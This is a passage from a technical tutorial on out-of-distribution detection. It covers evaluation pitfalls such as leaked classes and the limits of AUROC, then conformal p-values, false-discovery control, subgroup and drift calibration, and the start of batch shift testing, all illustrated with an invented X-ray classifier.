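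For the invented X-ray classifier, setting $M$ to one would mean training ten networks, each without one of the ten diagnoses. This would be a reasonable test for an unlisted disease but a poor one for a new scanner, because every excluded image would still come from the old scanners. Holding out a hospital would be a better test for a new scanner.

### A trained class among the OOD test images

Held-out classes are a fair test only if the network and the detector have never seen them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test that failed this condition, using scanned documents from the Tobacco collection with memos as the OOD class. The detector switches off parts of a network and scores a document by how the network's internal representation of it changes. Its AUROC was 0.326, so it ranked memos as more normal than held-out ID documents about two-thirds of the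 time.

The network had in fact learned memos as one of its classes, and the detector's fitting set contained them. Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detectors:

| Method | AUROC with memos in the fitting data | AUROC after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
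| Linear classifier trained with OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The last row suggests a test for such leaks. A network that has learned to recognise memos gives them distinctive features, so a classifier trained with labels can separate them almost perfectly. But a detector fitted on data that includes memos treats them as normal. Balachandran suspects a leak if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores stays below 0.65. Truly new classes can also be hard to detect, but a classifier trained with labels often separates them less well.

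He tried the test on CIFAR networks with 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean settings. It detected 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. These two datasets are so similar that the detectors perform poorly even without a leak. The same pair was the only one to fail among 24 common benchmark pairs, so the audit found no leak in the standard benchmarks. But the 52 settings share only four networks, which makes the evidence weaker than 52 independent settings would provide. On the original memos, the test raised an alarm in only two of five runs when it used the network's ordinary features.

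A direct comparison worked better. Balachandran refitted the detectors without the suspect class and left the network unchanged. In the 20 leaked settings, the best AUROC rose from between 0.25 and 0.78 to between 0.81 and 1.00. The comparison takes little computation, but it only shows that the class was in the detector's fitting set. To learn how well a detector finds an unknown disease, the X-ray developer would still have to train a network without that disease.

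Errors in the ID data can cause the opposite problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, re-examined 2,597 images from the ImageNet validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Their annotators agreed that 655 of these, or 1.3% of the full set of 50,000, showed something outside those classes. Another 962 contained a known class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

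X-rays showing unlisted diseases raise the threshold if they end up in the calibration set. Suppose 13 of the 999 calibration X-rays showed such diseases and all had very high scores. They would account for 13 of the roughly 50 alarms that a 5% threshold allows, so the detector would flag fewer than 4% of ordinary images and would also miss more OOD ones. A radiologist could reduce this error by reviewing the highest-scoring calibration images, provided that the developer removes only those with a confirmed unlisted disease.

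### Equal AUROC, different detectors

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In an invented example, two detectors both give 20 ID images the whole-number scores from 1 to 20, one image per score. There are also ten OOD images. Detector A gives all ten a score of 16.5, while detector B gives six a score of 21 and four a score of 10.5.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
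|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 10 × 16 = 160 of 200 | 6 × 20 + 4 × 10 = 160 of 200 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms (threshold 19) | 0% | 60% |
| Detection rate at 20% false alarms (threshold 16) | 100% | 60% |

A hospital that can tolerate only 5% false alarms should choose B, because A would detect nothing. If it can tolerate 20%, A is better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed the same effect with larger sets of simulated scores. Three detectors all had an AUROC of 0.847, but at 5% false alarms they detected 54%, 20% and 46% of the OOD inputs. FPR95 would reveal such differences.

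An AUROC can also be high for reasons unrelated to OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, such as a program landing a simulated spacecraft. A disturbance starts partway through a run, and everything after that point counts as OOD. When the researchers applied the same labels to runs without a disturbance, one detector still had an AUROC of 0.81, because its score changed over the course of an ordinary landing. When they matched ID and OOD moments by time, the detector's overall AUROC was only 0.54.

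The X-ray developer could make the same mistake by taking all the ID images from summer and all the OOD images from winter. The developer can check for this by replacing the OOD images with ordinary ones collected in the same way. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5.

### Measures that take the threshold into account

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. If every OOD input scores just above every ID input, the AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but a slight error in the threshold could cause many mistakes. They propose the *area under the threshold curve* (AUTC) for scores between 0 and 1. It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds, so lower values are better:

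$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1\big[\Pr(s_{\text{ID}}>t)+\Pr(s_{\text{OOD}}\le t)\big]\,dt.$$

The first part of the integral equals the mean ID score, and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score. The measure therefore reduces to

$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1+\bar s_{\text{ID}}-\bar s_{\text{OOD}}}{2}.$$

So AUTC depends only on the gap between two averages, which is a serious limitation for someone who needs few false alarms. Dividing the scores of detectors A and B by 21 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. Their AUTCs are almost the same on this scale, 0.357 and 0.350, although one detects nothing at 5% false alarms and the other detects 60%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that rescaling the scores changes the AUTC. They recommend also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold that is the same for every OOD test set.

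*Bounded AUKS* (2026) restricts the range of thresholds instead. At any threshold, the gap between the two score distributions is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The measure integrates this gap over an interval of thresholds that developers derive from normal data alone, as they would have to in deployment. Calculating the detection rate still requires OOD examples.

A more direct approach is to choose a threshold on one set of data and test it on another. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, do this for classifiers that should reject unknown classes. At a given threshold $t$, they calculate

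$$\text{OSA}(t)=\alpha\,C(t)+(1-\alpha)\,R(t),$$

where $C(t)$ is the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and $R(t)$ is the share of unknown images that it rejects. They find the threshold with the highest value on validation images and a surrogate set of unknowns. Then they apply it to test images with different unknowns and call the result *operational open-set accuracy*.

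Choosing thresholds on easier unknowns than those in the test can reverse a ranking of detectors by AUROC. In one experiment, Cruz and colleagues chose thresholds with unknown classes that were easy to tell from the known ones, then tested on difficult ones. Their own score, PostMax, divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector. It had a higher AUROC than the softmax score (0.77 versus 0.73) and a better FPR95, but lower operational accuracy (0.634 versus 0.673). The same reversal occurred with a second network. PostMax ranked the images better, but its threshold worked less well on the difficult unknowns than the softmax score's did.

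Cruz and colleagues usually set the weight $\alpha$ to the share of known images in the test. For a hospital where 5 of 500 daily images are OOD, $\alpha$ would be 0.99, and a system that never rejected anything would score almost as high as the classifier's ordinary accuracy. If missing an unlisted disease is much worse than a false alarm, the developer should choose a lower $\alpha$.

### Current results on near and far OOD

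The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* has an online leaderboard, and most new methods report results on its datasets. Mondal and colleagues list these AUROCs for detectors tuned on OpenOOD's own tuning sets, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
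| PLF | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.768 | 0.953 |
| VRA | 0.889 | 0.921 | 0.778 | 0.949 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Nearest neighbours ranks first on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet-1K, while ASH does the reverse. On ImageNet-1K, even the best near-OOD result is far below the worst far-OOD result, so an average of the two would not show how well a detector handles either. A hospital would still need to test any of these detectors on its own classifier before adopting it.

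Claims of the best results also rest on uneven comparisons. *RankOOD* (2025), which changes how the network is trained, reports the best near-OOD results with TinyImageNet as the ID data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes competing methods' results from their original papers and the leaderboard, and some results are missing. Small differences between results gathered this way may come more from tuning or training than from the detection score.

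The most demanding recent test uses the 655 OOD images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found inside ImageNet. Most benchmarks take their OOD images from other collections, so a detector may respond to differences in how people gathered the images. These 655 were collected the same way as the ID images, so they mainly test whether a detector detects a new class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined 21 detectors with eight classifiers, including some very large pretrained ones. The best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the OOD images at 5% false alarms. With the smallest classifier, a ResNet-50, even the best detector missed 80.2%. Models that match images with text did worse with the usual output scores, missing at least 87%. No method in the study had an FPR95 below 51%. These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for one of the known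 classes, and detectors do much better on ordinary near-OOD benchmarks. But a disease outside the model's known classes would be similarly hard to detect if radiologists confuse it with pneumonia.

Scores based on the Mahalanobis distance worked best for six of the eight classifiers. All six scale the features to length one before fitting the distance, and some also correct for features that are common to all classes. The plain Mahalanobis score had done badly in the *RankOOD* comparison, where its FPR95 for near OOD was 79% and the softmax score's was 55%. The scaling and the newer classifiers may both have contributed to the difference. In the best combination of classifier and detector, the detector beat the second-best one by only 2.8 percentage points.

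### A test with an unused kind of OOD input

A developer can't test every OOD input that might arrive, but can find out how a detector copes with at least one kind that had no influence on its design. Keeping back some images from each kind is not enough, because the detector would already be tuned to that kind. For the invented X-ray classifier, a test could go as follows:

1. Divide the ID images by patient into the four sets, and have a radiologist look for mislabelled or unlisted conditions.
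2. List several kinds of OOD input that could plausibly occur, such as side-view X-rays, an unlisted disease and images from another scanner. Assign whole kinds to tuning or testing. Here the developer could tune on excluded diagnoses and side views, and keep the other scanner for the test.
3. Choose the score and its parameters on the tuning set. Compare candidates by their detection rate at the false-alarm rate that the hospital can accept, and check how much the ranking changes when one kind of tuning image is left out.
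4. Set a single threshold on the calibration images.
5. Run the detector once on the test set. Report the false-alarm rate, and report the detection rate separately for new images of each tuning kind and for the unused kind.
6. Repeat the measurement with ordinary images in place of the OOD ones, collected at a different time. A detection rate well above the false-alarm rate would suggest that the detector is responding to something other than the intended difference.

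With 1,001 ID test images, the measured false-alarm rate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The detection rate would be less certain. If the detector flagged 60 of 100 images from the unused scanner, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%. That estimate would apply only to similar scanners.

The test loses its value if the developer responds to a poor result by adjusting the detector and testing it again on the same images. The images from the previously unused scanner are then part of the tuning data, so the next test needs another kind of OOD input.

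## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal p-values

A raw score, such as an energy of −4.04, is hard to interpret without knowing how often normal images score at least as high. A *conformal p-value* gives this information by ranking the new score among the scores of the calibration images. If the calibration scores are $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\left|\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}\right|}{n+1}.$$

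Suppose 12 of the 999 calibration images in the invented X-ray example score at least as high as a new image. The new image's p-value is then 13/1,000 = 0.013. An image that scores higher than all 999 gets the smallest possible value, 0.001.

The detector flags an image if its p-value is at most $\alpha$, a level the hospital chooses. With $\alpha=0.05$, it flags an image if no more than 49 calibration images score at least as high, so the threshold is the 50th highest calibration score.

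### Why at most a share α of normal inputs raises an alarm

The proof needs only ranks. Assume that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order one takes them. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Let $R$ be the rank of the new score among all $n+1$ scores, counted from the highest. If there are no ties, $R$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$, because nothing distinguishes the new image from the others. The p-value equals $R/(n+1)$, so

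$$\Pr(p\le\alpha)=\Pr\big(R\le(n+1)\alpha\big)=\frac{\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The formula counts calibration images that tie with the new image as if they were more extreme, so ties can only raise the p-value and make false alarms rarer.

With 999 calibration images and $\alpha=0.05$, the probability of a false alarm on a normal image is exactly 50/1,000, or an average of 25 false alarms a day among 500 normal images. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so it applies to the softmax, Mahalanobis and density scores.

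The added 1 stands for the new image itself, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. With nine calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so a detector with $\alpha=0.05$ never raises an alarm. Without the added 1, any image that scored higher than all nine would have a p-value of zero and raise an alarm. This would happen to 10% of normal images, twice the intended rate.

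The proof also requires the developer to fix the score before calibration, without using the calibration images. *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) shows what can happen otherwise. Khosla and Gangadharaiah studied classifiers that sort requests to a dialogue system by what the user wants and reject requests of unknown types. They first chose the rejection threshold on the same validation data they had used to tune the classifier. They did not use p-values, but a conformal threshold would have had the same problem.

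On CLINC, a dataset with 150 types of request, accuracy with the Mahalanobis score was 97.0% on the validation data and 83.7% on the test data. With a score that measures similarity to the closest validation request, accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 52.3%. Both scores had a test AUROC above 0.97, so they still ranked the requests well and only the threshold was wrong. Khosla and Gangadharaiah then set aside a third of the ID validation data for choosing the threshold and tuned the classifier on the rest. Test accuracy rose to 92.1% with the Mahalanobis score and 91.8% with the similarity score.

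They suspect the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation data. The similarity score probably had a simpler problem too, because a validation request could match itself perfectly.

A developer can check the calibration with more normal images. Their p-values should be close to uniform, with about 10% below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*). If the X-ray developer runs the 1,001 ID test images through the detector, about 3% to 7% should have p-values of 0.05 or less. A result outside this range would suggest that the test and calibration images are not exchangeable.

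### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but a hospital uses only one. If its calibration images happen to score low, the threshold will stay too low until someone recalibrates the detector.

Let $u_i$ be the probability that a new normal image scores higher than calibration image $i$. If scores are continuous, these $n$ probabilities behave like independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 50th highest calibration score, so the detector's true false-alarm rate is the 50th smallest $u_i$. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform random numbers has a $\text{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k)$ distribution, so the false-alarm rate has a $\text{Beta}(50,\,n-49)$ distribution.

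With 999 images, the false-alarm rate therefore follows a $\text{Beta}(50, 950)$ distribution and lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. The hospital could average 18 to 32 false alarms a day. With 99 images, the distribution is $\text{Beta}(5, 95)$ and the range is about 2% to 10%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that the relative spread of the actual false-alarm rate across calibration sets is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration images and $\alpha$ is the threshold. A threshold of 1% therefore needs about five times as many calibration images as a threshold of 5% for the same relative precision. Even with 1,600 images, the actual false-alarm rate at a 1% threshold could be above 1.5%.

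A hospital may want a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds for its own calibration set. If the developer fixes $\alpha$ in advance, they can choose a stricter threshold using only the Beta distribution. With 999 images, using the 41st highest score instead of the 50th keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets, and lowers the average rate to 4.1%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Tong and colleagues that chooses thresholds by rank in this way.

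Bates and colleagues solve the harder problem of making the p-values valid for every $\alpha$ at once, so that the developer can choose the level later or use the p-values in another procedure. They replace each p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger value $b_i$. One version of the correction is

$$b_i=1-\delta^{1/k}\left(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n+1-i-j}{n-j}\right)^{1/k},\qquad k=\frac{n}{2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the corrected p-values are valid at all levels. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. A detector with $\alpha=0.05$ then flags only images that score higher than the 33rd highest calibration score, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 3.3%. The correction is designed to be mild for small p-values. An older correction adds the same amount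 to every p-value, about 0.039 here, so a detector with $\alpha=0.01$ would never flag anything.

### How many of the alarms are correct

In the earlier example with 5 OOD images among 500 a day, roughly six in seven alarms were false. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detection rate is $d$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

With the example's 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate, this gives about 14%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to 45% if the detection rate stayed at 80%, although a stricter threshold would probably catch fewer OOD images. At the same detection rate, getting 90% correct alarms would require $\alpha$ below 0.09%. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, so no image could trigger an alarm at that threshold.

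Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, report a case from drug discovery in which 3% of several thousand molecules were active against an HIV target. They used conformal prediction, which gives each molecule a set of possible labels that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. They then selected the molecules whose set contained only the label "active", which would have gone on to expensive testing. With the probability set to 90%, the sets were wrong for almost exactly 10% of all molecules, as intended, but the errors were concentrated among the selected molecules, about 80% of which were inactive. Even at 99%, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

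### Limiting the share of false alarms

If staff have to investigate every flagged image, the hospital may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of normal images flagged. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the *false discovery rate*. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a target $q$ for a group of $m$ images:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
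2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le kq/m$.
3. Flag the images with the $k$ smallest p-values, or none if no $k$ meets the condition.

At most about $m\times kq/m=kq$ normal images should have p-values below the cutoff $kq/m$ by chance. So if the procedure flags $k$ images, at most a share $q$ of them should be false alarms. This argument is only a heuristic because $k$ depends on the p-values, but the full proof gives the same limit.

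The original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent. If the calibration images happen to score low, the p-values of all new images tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of positive dependence, on average over calibration sets.

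Other procedures are less robust. Fisher's test combines a batch's p-values by adding their logarithms. With $n$ calibration images and $m$ new ones, the shared calibration set causes a correlation of only $1/(n+2)$ between the terms for any two normal images, but a large batch has so many pairs that the variance of the sum grows by a factor of about $1+m/n$. When new images outnumber calibration images three to one, Bates and colleagues derive a true false-alarm rate of 20.5% for a nominal rate of 5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate would be about 72% or more. Their formula gives about 9% even for a single day's 500 images with 999 calibration images. They provide a corrected version of the test.

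Benjamini–Hochberg can also miss every OOD image when they are rare. With 500 images and a target of 10%, the cutoff for $k$ flags is $k\times0.1/500=0.0002k$. Since no p-value can be smaller than 0.001, the procedure flags nothing unless at least five images score higher than all 999 calibration images, or at least ten have p-values of 0.002 or less, and so on. If exactly 5 of the 500 images are OOD and one of them doesn't score higher than all the calibration images, the procedure may flag none.

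Testing a whole week's images together would not help, because if the procedure flags any images, it has to flag at least a share $1/\big(q(n+1)\big)$ of them, or 1% here, whatever the size of the group. With 4,999 calibration images, it could flag a single image out of 500.

The target also holds only on average. On a day with no OOD images, every alarm is false, so a 10% target means the procedure may flag something on up to 10% of such days. A particular calibration set may do worse, and the corrected p-values protect against this. Bates and colleagues measured how much the correction reduces detection on several public datasets. They scored the data with an Isolation Forest, made 10% of each test set outliers, and aimed for a false discovery rate of 20%, using a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates the share of normal inputs. The table gives the 90th percentile of the false discovery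 rate across calibration sets, followed by the average detection rate.

| Dataset | False discovery rate, uncorrected | False discovery rate, corrected | Detection rate, uncorrected | Detection rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

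The correction removes almost no detections when the score separates outliers clearly, as on the Shuttle data, but it removes more than three-quarters of them on the Digits data. A hospital with a weak detector might do better to collect more calibration images, which directly reduces the variation between calibration sets.

Researchers are still extending these methods. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives simultaneous upper limits on the actual share of alarms that are false, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits only the average share. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use the fact that OOD inputs often cluster, for example at particular hours or places.

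If the X-ray developer lowered the p-values of all images from a ward with many suspicious ones, this would treat new images differently from calibration images and break exchangeability. Sun and colleagues instead pair each new input with an additional held-out normal one and give both the same weight. They calculate the weights so that swapping the members of a pair would not change them. The method then uses the normal members to estimate the number of false alarms. It requires one additional held-out image for each new one, or 500 for a day's X-rays.

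### Subgroups with higher false-alarm rates

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have very different rates for different groups. Suppose 10% of the normal X-rays show children, and these images tend to have higher scores because the training data contain few of them. The detector could flag 23% of the children's X-rays and 3% of the adults' and still have an overall rate of $0.1\times23\%+0.9\times3\%=5\%$.

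Araz and Spannowsky show how an overall check can miss this. They simulated normal data in six groups whose scores increased from one group to the next, and calibrated on all six together. The p-values looked valid overall. But their average, which should have been 0.5 in every group, ranged from 0.66 in the lowest-scoring group to 0.33 in the highest.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call *Mondrian* calibration. The same proof from ranks then applies within each group. The developer has to define the groups before looking at the new scores, and each group needs enough calibration images. With only 100 images of children, the smallest possible p-value for a child would be about 0.01, and the true false-alarm rate could again be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

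Groups can also be the classifier's classes. The correct class of a new input is unknown, so the developer uses the predicted class $\hat y(x)$ for both new and calibration inputs:

$$p_{\text{class}}(x)=\frac{1+\left|\{i:\hat y_i=\hat y(x),\ s_i\ge s(x)\}\right|}{1+\left|\{i:\hat y_i=\hat y(x)\}\right|}.$$

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the spectra of supernovae and other astronomical objects that change in brightness. The target false-alarm rate was 2.5%, and the rates for five of the seven classes were within 2 percentage points of it. The other two rates were 8.3% for cataclysmic variables, which had 60 calibration spectra, and 21.3% for tidal disruption events (stars torn apart by black holes), which had 42.

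Sasli and colleagues attribute these two results to the small calibration samples, which do make such errors more likely, but there may be another cause. Two other classes had only 32 and 18 calibration spectra, so their smallest possible p-values were 0.030 and 0.053. Under the formula above, the detector could not have flagged anything in either class at 2.5%, yet Sasli and colleagues report that it detected every rare object assigned to those two classes. Some of the thresholds must come from a different calculation, which could also have affected the false-alarm rates.

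They also sorted ordinary spectra by anomaly score, this time with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. About 25% of the spectra in the highest-scoring fifth raised a false alarm, and none of the others did. Sasli and colleagues call this a known mathematical property, not a calibration failure. The detector flags the highest scores, so all the false alarms fall in the top fifth, and 5% of all spectra is 25% of that fifth. Astronomers who look only at high-scoring spectra will still see the higher rate.

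To even out the rates, Sasli and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of predicted class and anomaly-score quintile. Within each combination, they flag the spectra the classifier is least certain about. In a cross-validated comparison, this reduced the false-alarm rate in the top quintile from 17.6% to 4.7%. The new thresholds also flag about 5% of the ordinary spectra with the lowest anomaly scores, which may not suit astronomers searching for new kinds of object.

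### When normal data drifts

Calibration images get older, and the normal images that a hospital receives may change. A simple bound limits how much this can raise the false-alarm rate. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal images at calibration and $Q$ their distribution now. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of images:

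$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

For a given calibration set, let $A$ be the set of images that the detector flags. The definition immediately gives $Q(A)\le P(A)+\text{TV}(P,Q)$. The average of $P(A)$ over calibration sets is at most $\alpha$, so

$$\Pr_Q(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha+\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which concerns language-model classifiers for tasks such as detecting phishing emails, states the same bound. If the distance is 0.02, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can rise to at most 7%, or 35 false alarms a day instead of 25.

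The bound can far exceed the actual false-alarm rate when the change is larger. Suppose the detector that flags 23% of children and 3% of adults moves to a hospital where half the patients are children, and the images within each age group stay the same. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the bound is 45%, but the actual false-alarm rate is $0.5\times23\%+0.5\times3\%=13\%$. If a new scanner leaves a recognisable mark on every image, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. The developer can instead use the distance between the score distributions, which is never larger, but measuring the false-alarm rate on recent normal images is more direct.

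*Weighted calibration* corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs. It gives each calibration image the weight $w(x)=dQ/dP$, which is how many times more common such images are now than they were at calibration:

$$p_w(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s(x)}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}.$$

At the hospital where children have risen from 10% to 50% of patients, images of children get a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and images of adults a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 images of children and 899 of adults, and that 12 of the images of children and 8 of the images of adults score at least as high as a new image of a child. The ordinary p-value is 21/1,000 = 0.021. The weighted p-value is $(5+12\times5+8\times0.56)/(5+100\times5+899\times0.56)\approx0.069$, so the detector no longer flags the image at 5%. Weighting restores the false-alarm rate for the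 hospital as a whole, but the rate may still be higher for children than for adults.

Araz and Spannowsky tested weighting on simulated normal scores that had grown by 25% since calibration. Without weights, the false-alarm rate was about 10% instead of the nominal 5%, and the correct weights reduced it to about 4.5%. They also applied the method to public data that imitate a search for new particles. With unweighted p-values, ordinary background events looked like a signal of about 46 standard deviations, and weighting removed it.

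The developer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled new images, and errors in the weights can raise the false-alarm rate. If some of those images are OOD, the developer may fit the weights to them as if they were part of the new normal mix, which would make OOD images harder to detect.

Weighting also requires overlap between the old and new data. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) stress that weighting cannot correct for kinds of input that the calibration data lack. Weighting images from the two original hospitals cannot show how normal images from the third hospital's scanner would score. The developer would have to collect normal images from that scanner and calibrate on them.

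Weighted p-values may also lack the positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg relies on. Araz and Spannowsky recommend a stricter version that is valid under any dependence. It divides the target by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, so with $m=500$ images a 10% target becomes about 1.5%. Hennhöfer and colleagues instead suggest a procedure designed for weighted p-values.

### A recipe and its software

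The calculation itself takes two lines of Python, with `cal` and `new` as arrays of scores:

```python
p = (1 + (cal[None, :] >= new[:, None]).sum(axis=1)) / (len(cal) + 1)
flag = p <= 0.05
```

The rest of the work is mostly in choosing and checking the data. For the invented X-ray classifier, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train the classifier, choose the score and fix all its parameters.
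2. Decide whether to limit the share of normal images flagged or the share of alarms that are false, and choose $\alpha$ or $q$.
3. Decide how many calibration images to collect. To flag anything at level $\alpha$, the detector needs $n\ge1/\alpha-1$, and a precise false-alarm rate takes many more. To flag as little as a share $r$ of images with Benjamini–Hochberg, it needs $n+1\ge1/(qr)$.
4. Collect them in the same way as the normal images that the detector will meet, and use one image per patient.
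5. Calculate the p-values. If the limit has to hold for this particular calibration set, use the stricter rank or the correction of Bates and colleagues.
6. Check the false-alarm rate on separate normal images, both overall and for each important group.
7. Recalibrate after any change to the classifier or the score.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *ConformalGuard* warns that confirmed legitimate emails are not a random sample of legitimate emails, because a system cleared them automatically, an analyst reviewed them or a customer confirmed them. A hospital that calibrated only on X-rays its radiologists found easy would set the threshold too low. High-scoring OOD images in the calibration set, such as those of the unlisted diseases in the previous section, would make the threshold too high. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination reduced the false-alarm rate from a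 nominal 5% to about 0.9%.

For the last step, *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the updated model, collecting a new set of legitimate examples and recalculating all their scores before deployment. Old calibration scores are not comparable with a new model's scores.

Hennhöfer and colleagues provide these methods in a Python package called *nonconform*. A developer can pass an existing detector to its `ConformalDetector` class and calibrate it with `.calibrate()`. Calling `.select()` then calculates p-values and applies Benjamini–Hochberg. `ConditionalEmpirical` adds the correction for a single calibration set, and a weight estimator switches to the weighted method. The package also includes conformal martingales, which accumulate evidence from a stream of p-values. In a demonstration on the Shuttle data with 1,000 calibration examples and a 20% target, 18% of the flagged inputs were false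 alarms and the detection rate was 99%.

This approach does not work with detectors whose scores depend on the other data processed at the same time. Hennhöfer and colleagues list COPOD and ECOD, both in the PyOD library, as examples. They also offer a smoothed estimate that allows p-values below $1/(n+1)$, but it is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. Other conformal packages, such as MAPIE, crepes and puncc, focus on classification and regression.

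### Valid p-values can still miss OOD inputs

The rank-based proof also holds for a score that ignores the image and draws a random number. With $\alpha=0.05$, a detector using this score would flag 5% of normal images and 5% of OOD images, so its p-values would be valid but useless for detecting OOD inputs.

Real scores can come close to this. On ALOI, a dataset derived from images of objects, the detector of Bates and colleagues kept the false discovery rate well below its 20% target, but its average detection rate rounded to zero. The Mahalanobis score that barely separated dogs from the cats, airplanes and trucks in its training data would also give valid p-values but detect few dogs at a low false-alarm rate. Calibration sets the threshold but barely changes the ranking of inputs, so it cannot correct a score that ranks OOD inputs as normal.

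A developer who has representative examples of what the detector must catch can calibrate on those instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* does this for camera-based alarms, limiting the share of fires missed instead of the share of false alarms. The X-ray developer could do the same with images of one unlisted disease, but the limit would apply only to new images exchangeable with those examples.

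## Testing a batch of inputs for a shift

A detector that checks images one at a time may miss a slight change that a new scanner makes to every image, even if the change is obvious across a whole day's images. Suppose that scores for ordinary images in the invented X-ray example follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the third hospital's scanner raises every score by 0.2. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags only 7.4% of the new images. But the average of a day's 500 scores varies far less than a single score. The difference between that average and the average of 999 held-out scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/500+1/999}\approx0.055$, so a rise of 0.2 is about 3.7 standard deviations. A test that compares the two averages, also with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the change on about 98% of days.

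Testing a batch can also reveal a change in the mix of familiar images. If the classifier normally diagnoses pneumonia in 10% of X-rays and processes 500 a day, it will diagnose pneumonia about 50 times a day, give or take 7. A day with 100 such diagnoses would be very unusual, even if each of the 100 images looked like an ordinary case of pneumonia.

A *two-sample test* measures the difference between a batch of new inputs and a *reference sample* of held-out data. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. The developer chooses a level $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below it.

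### Measures of difference

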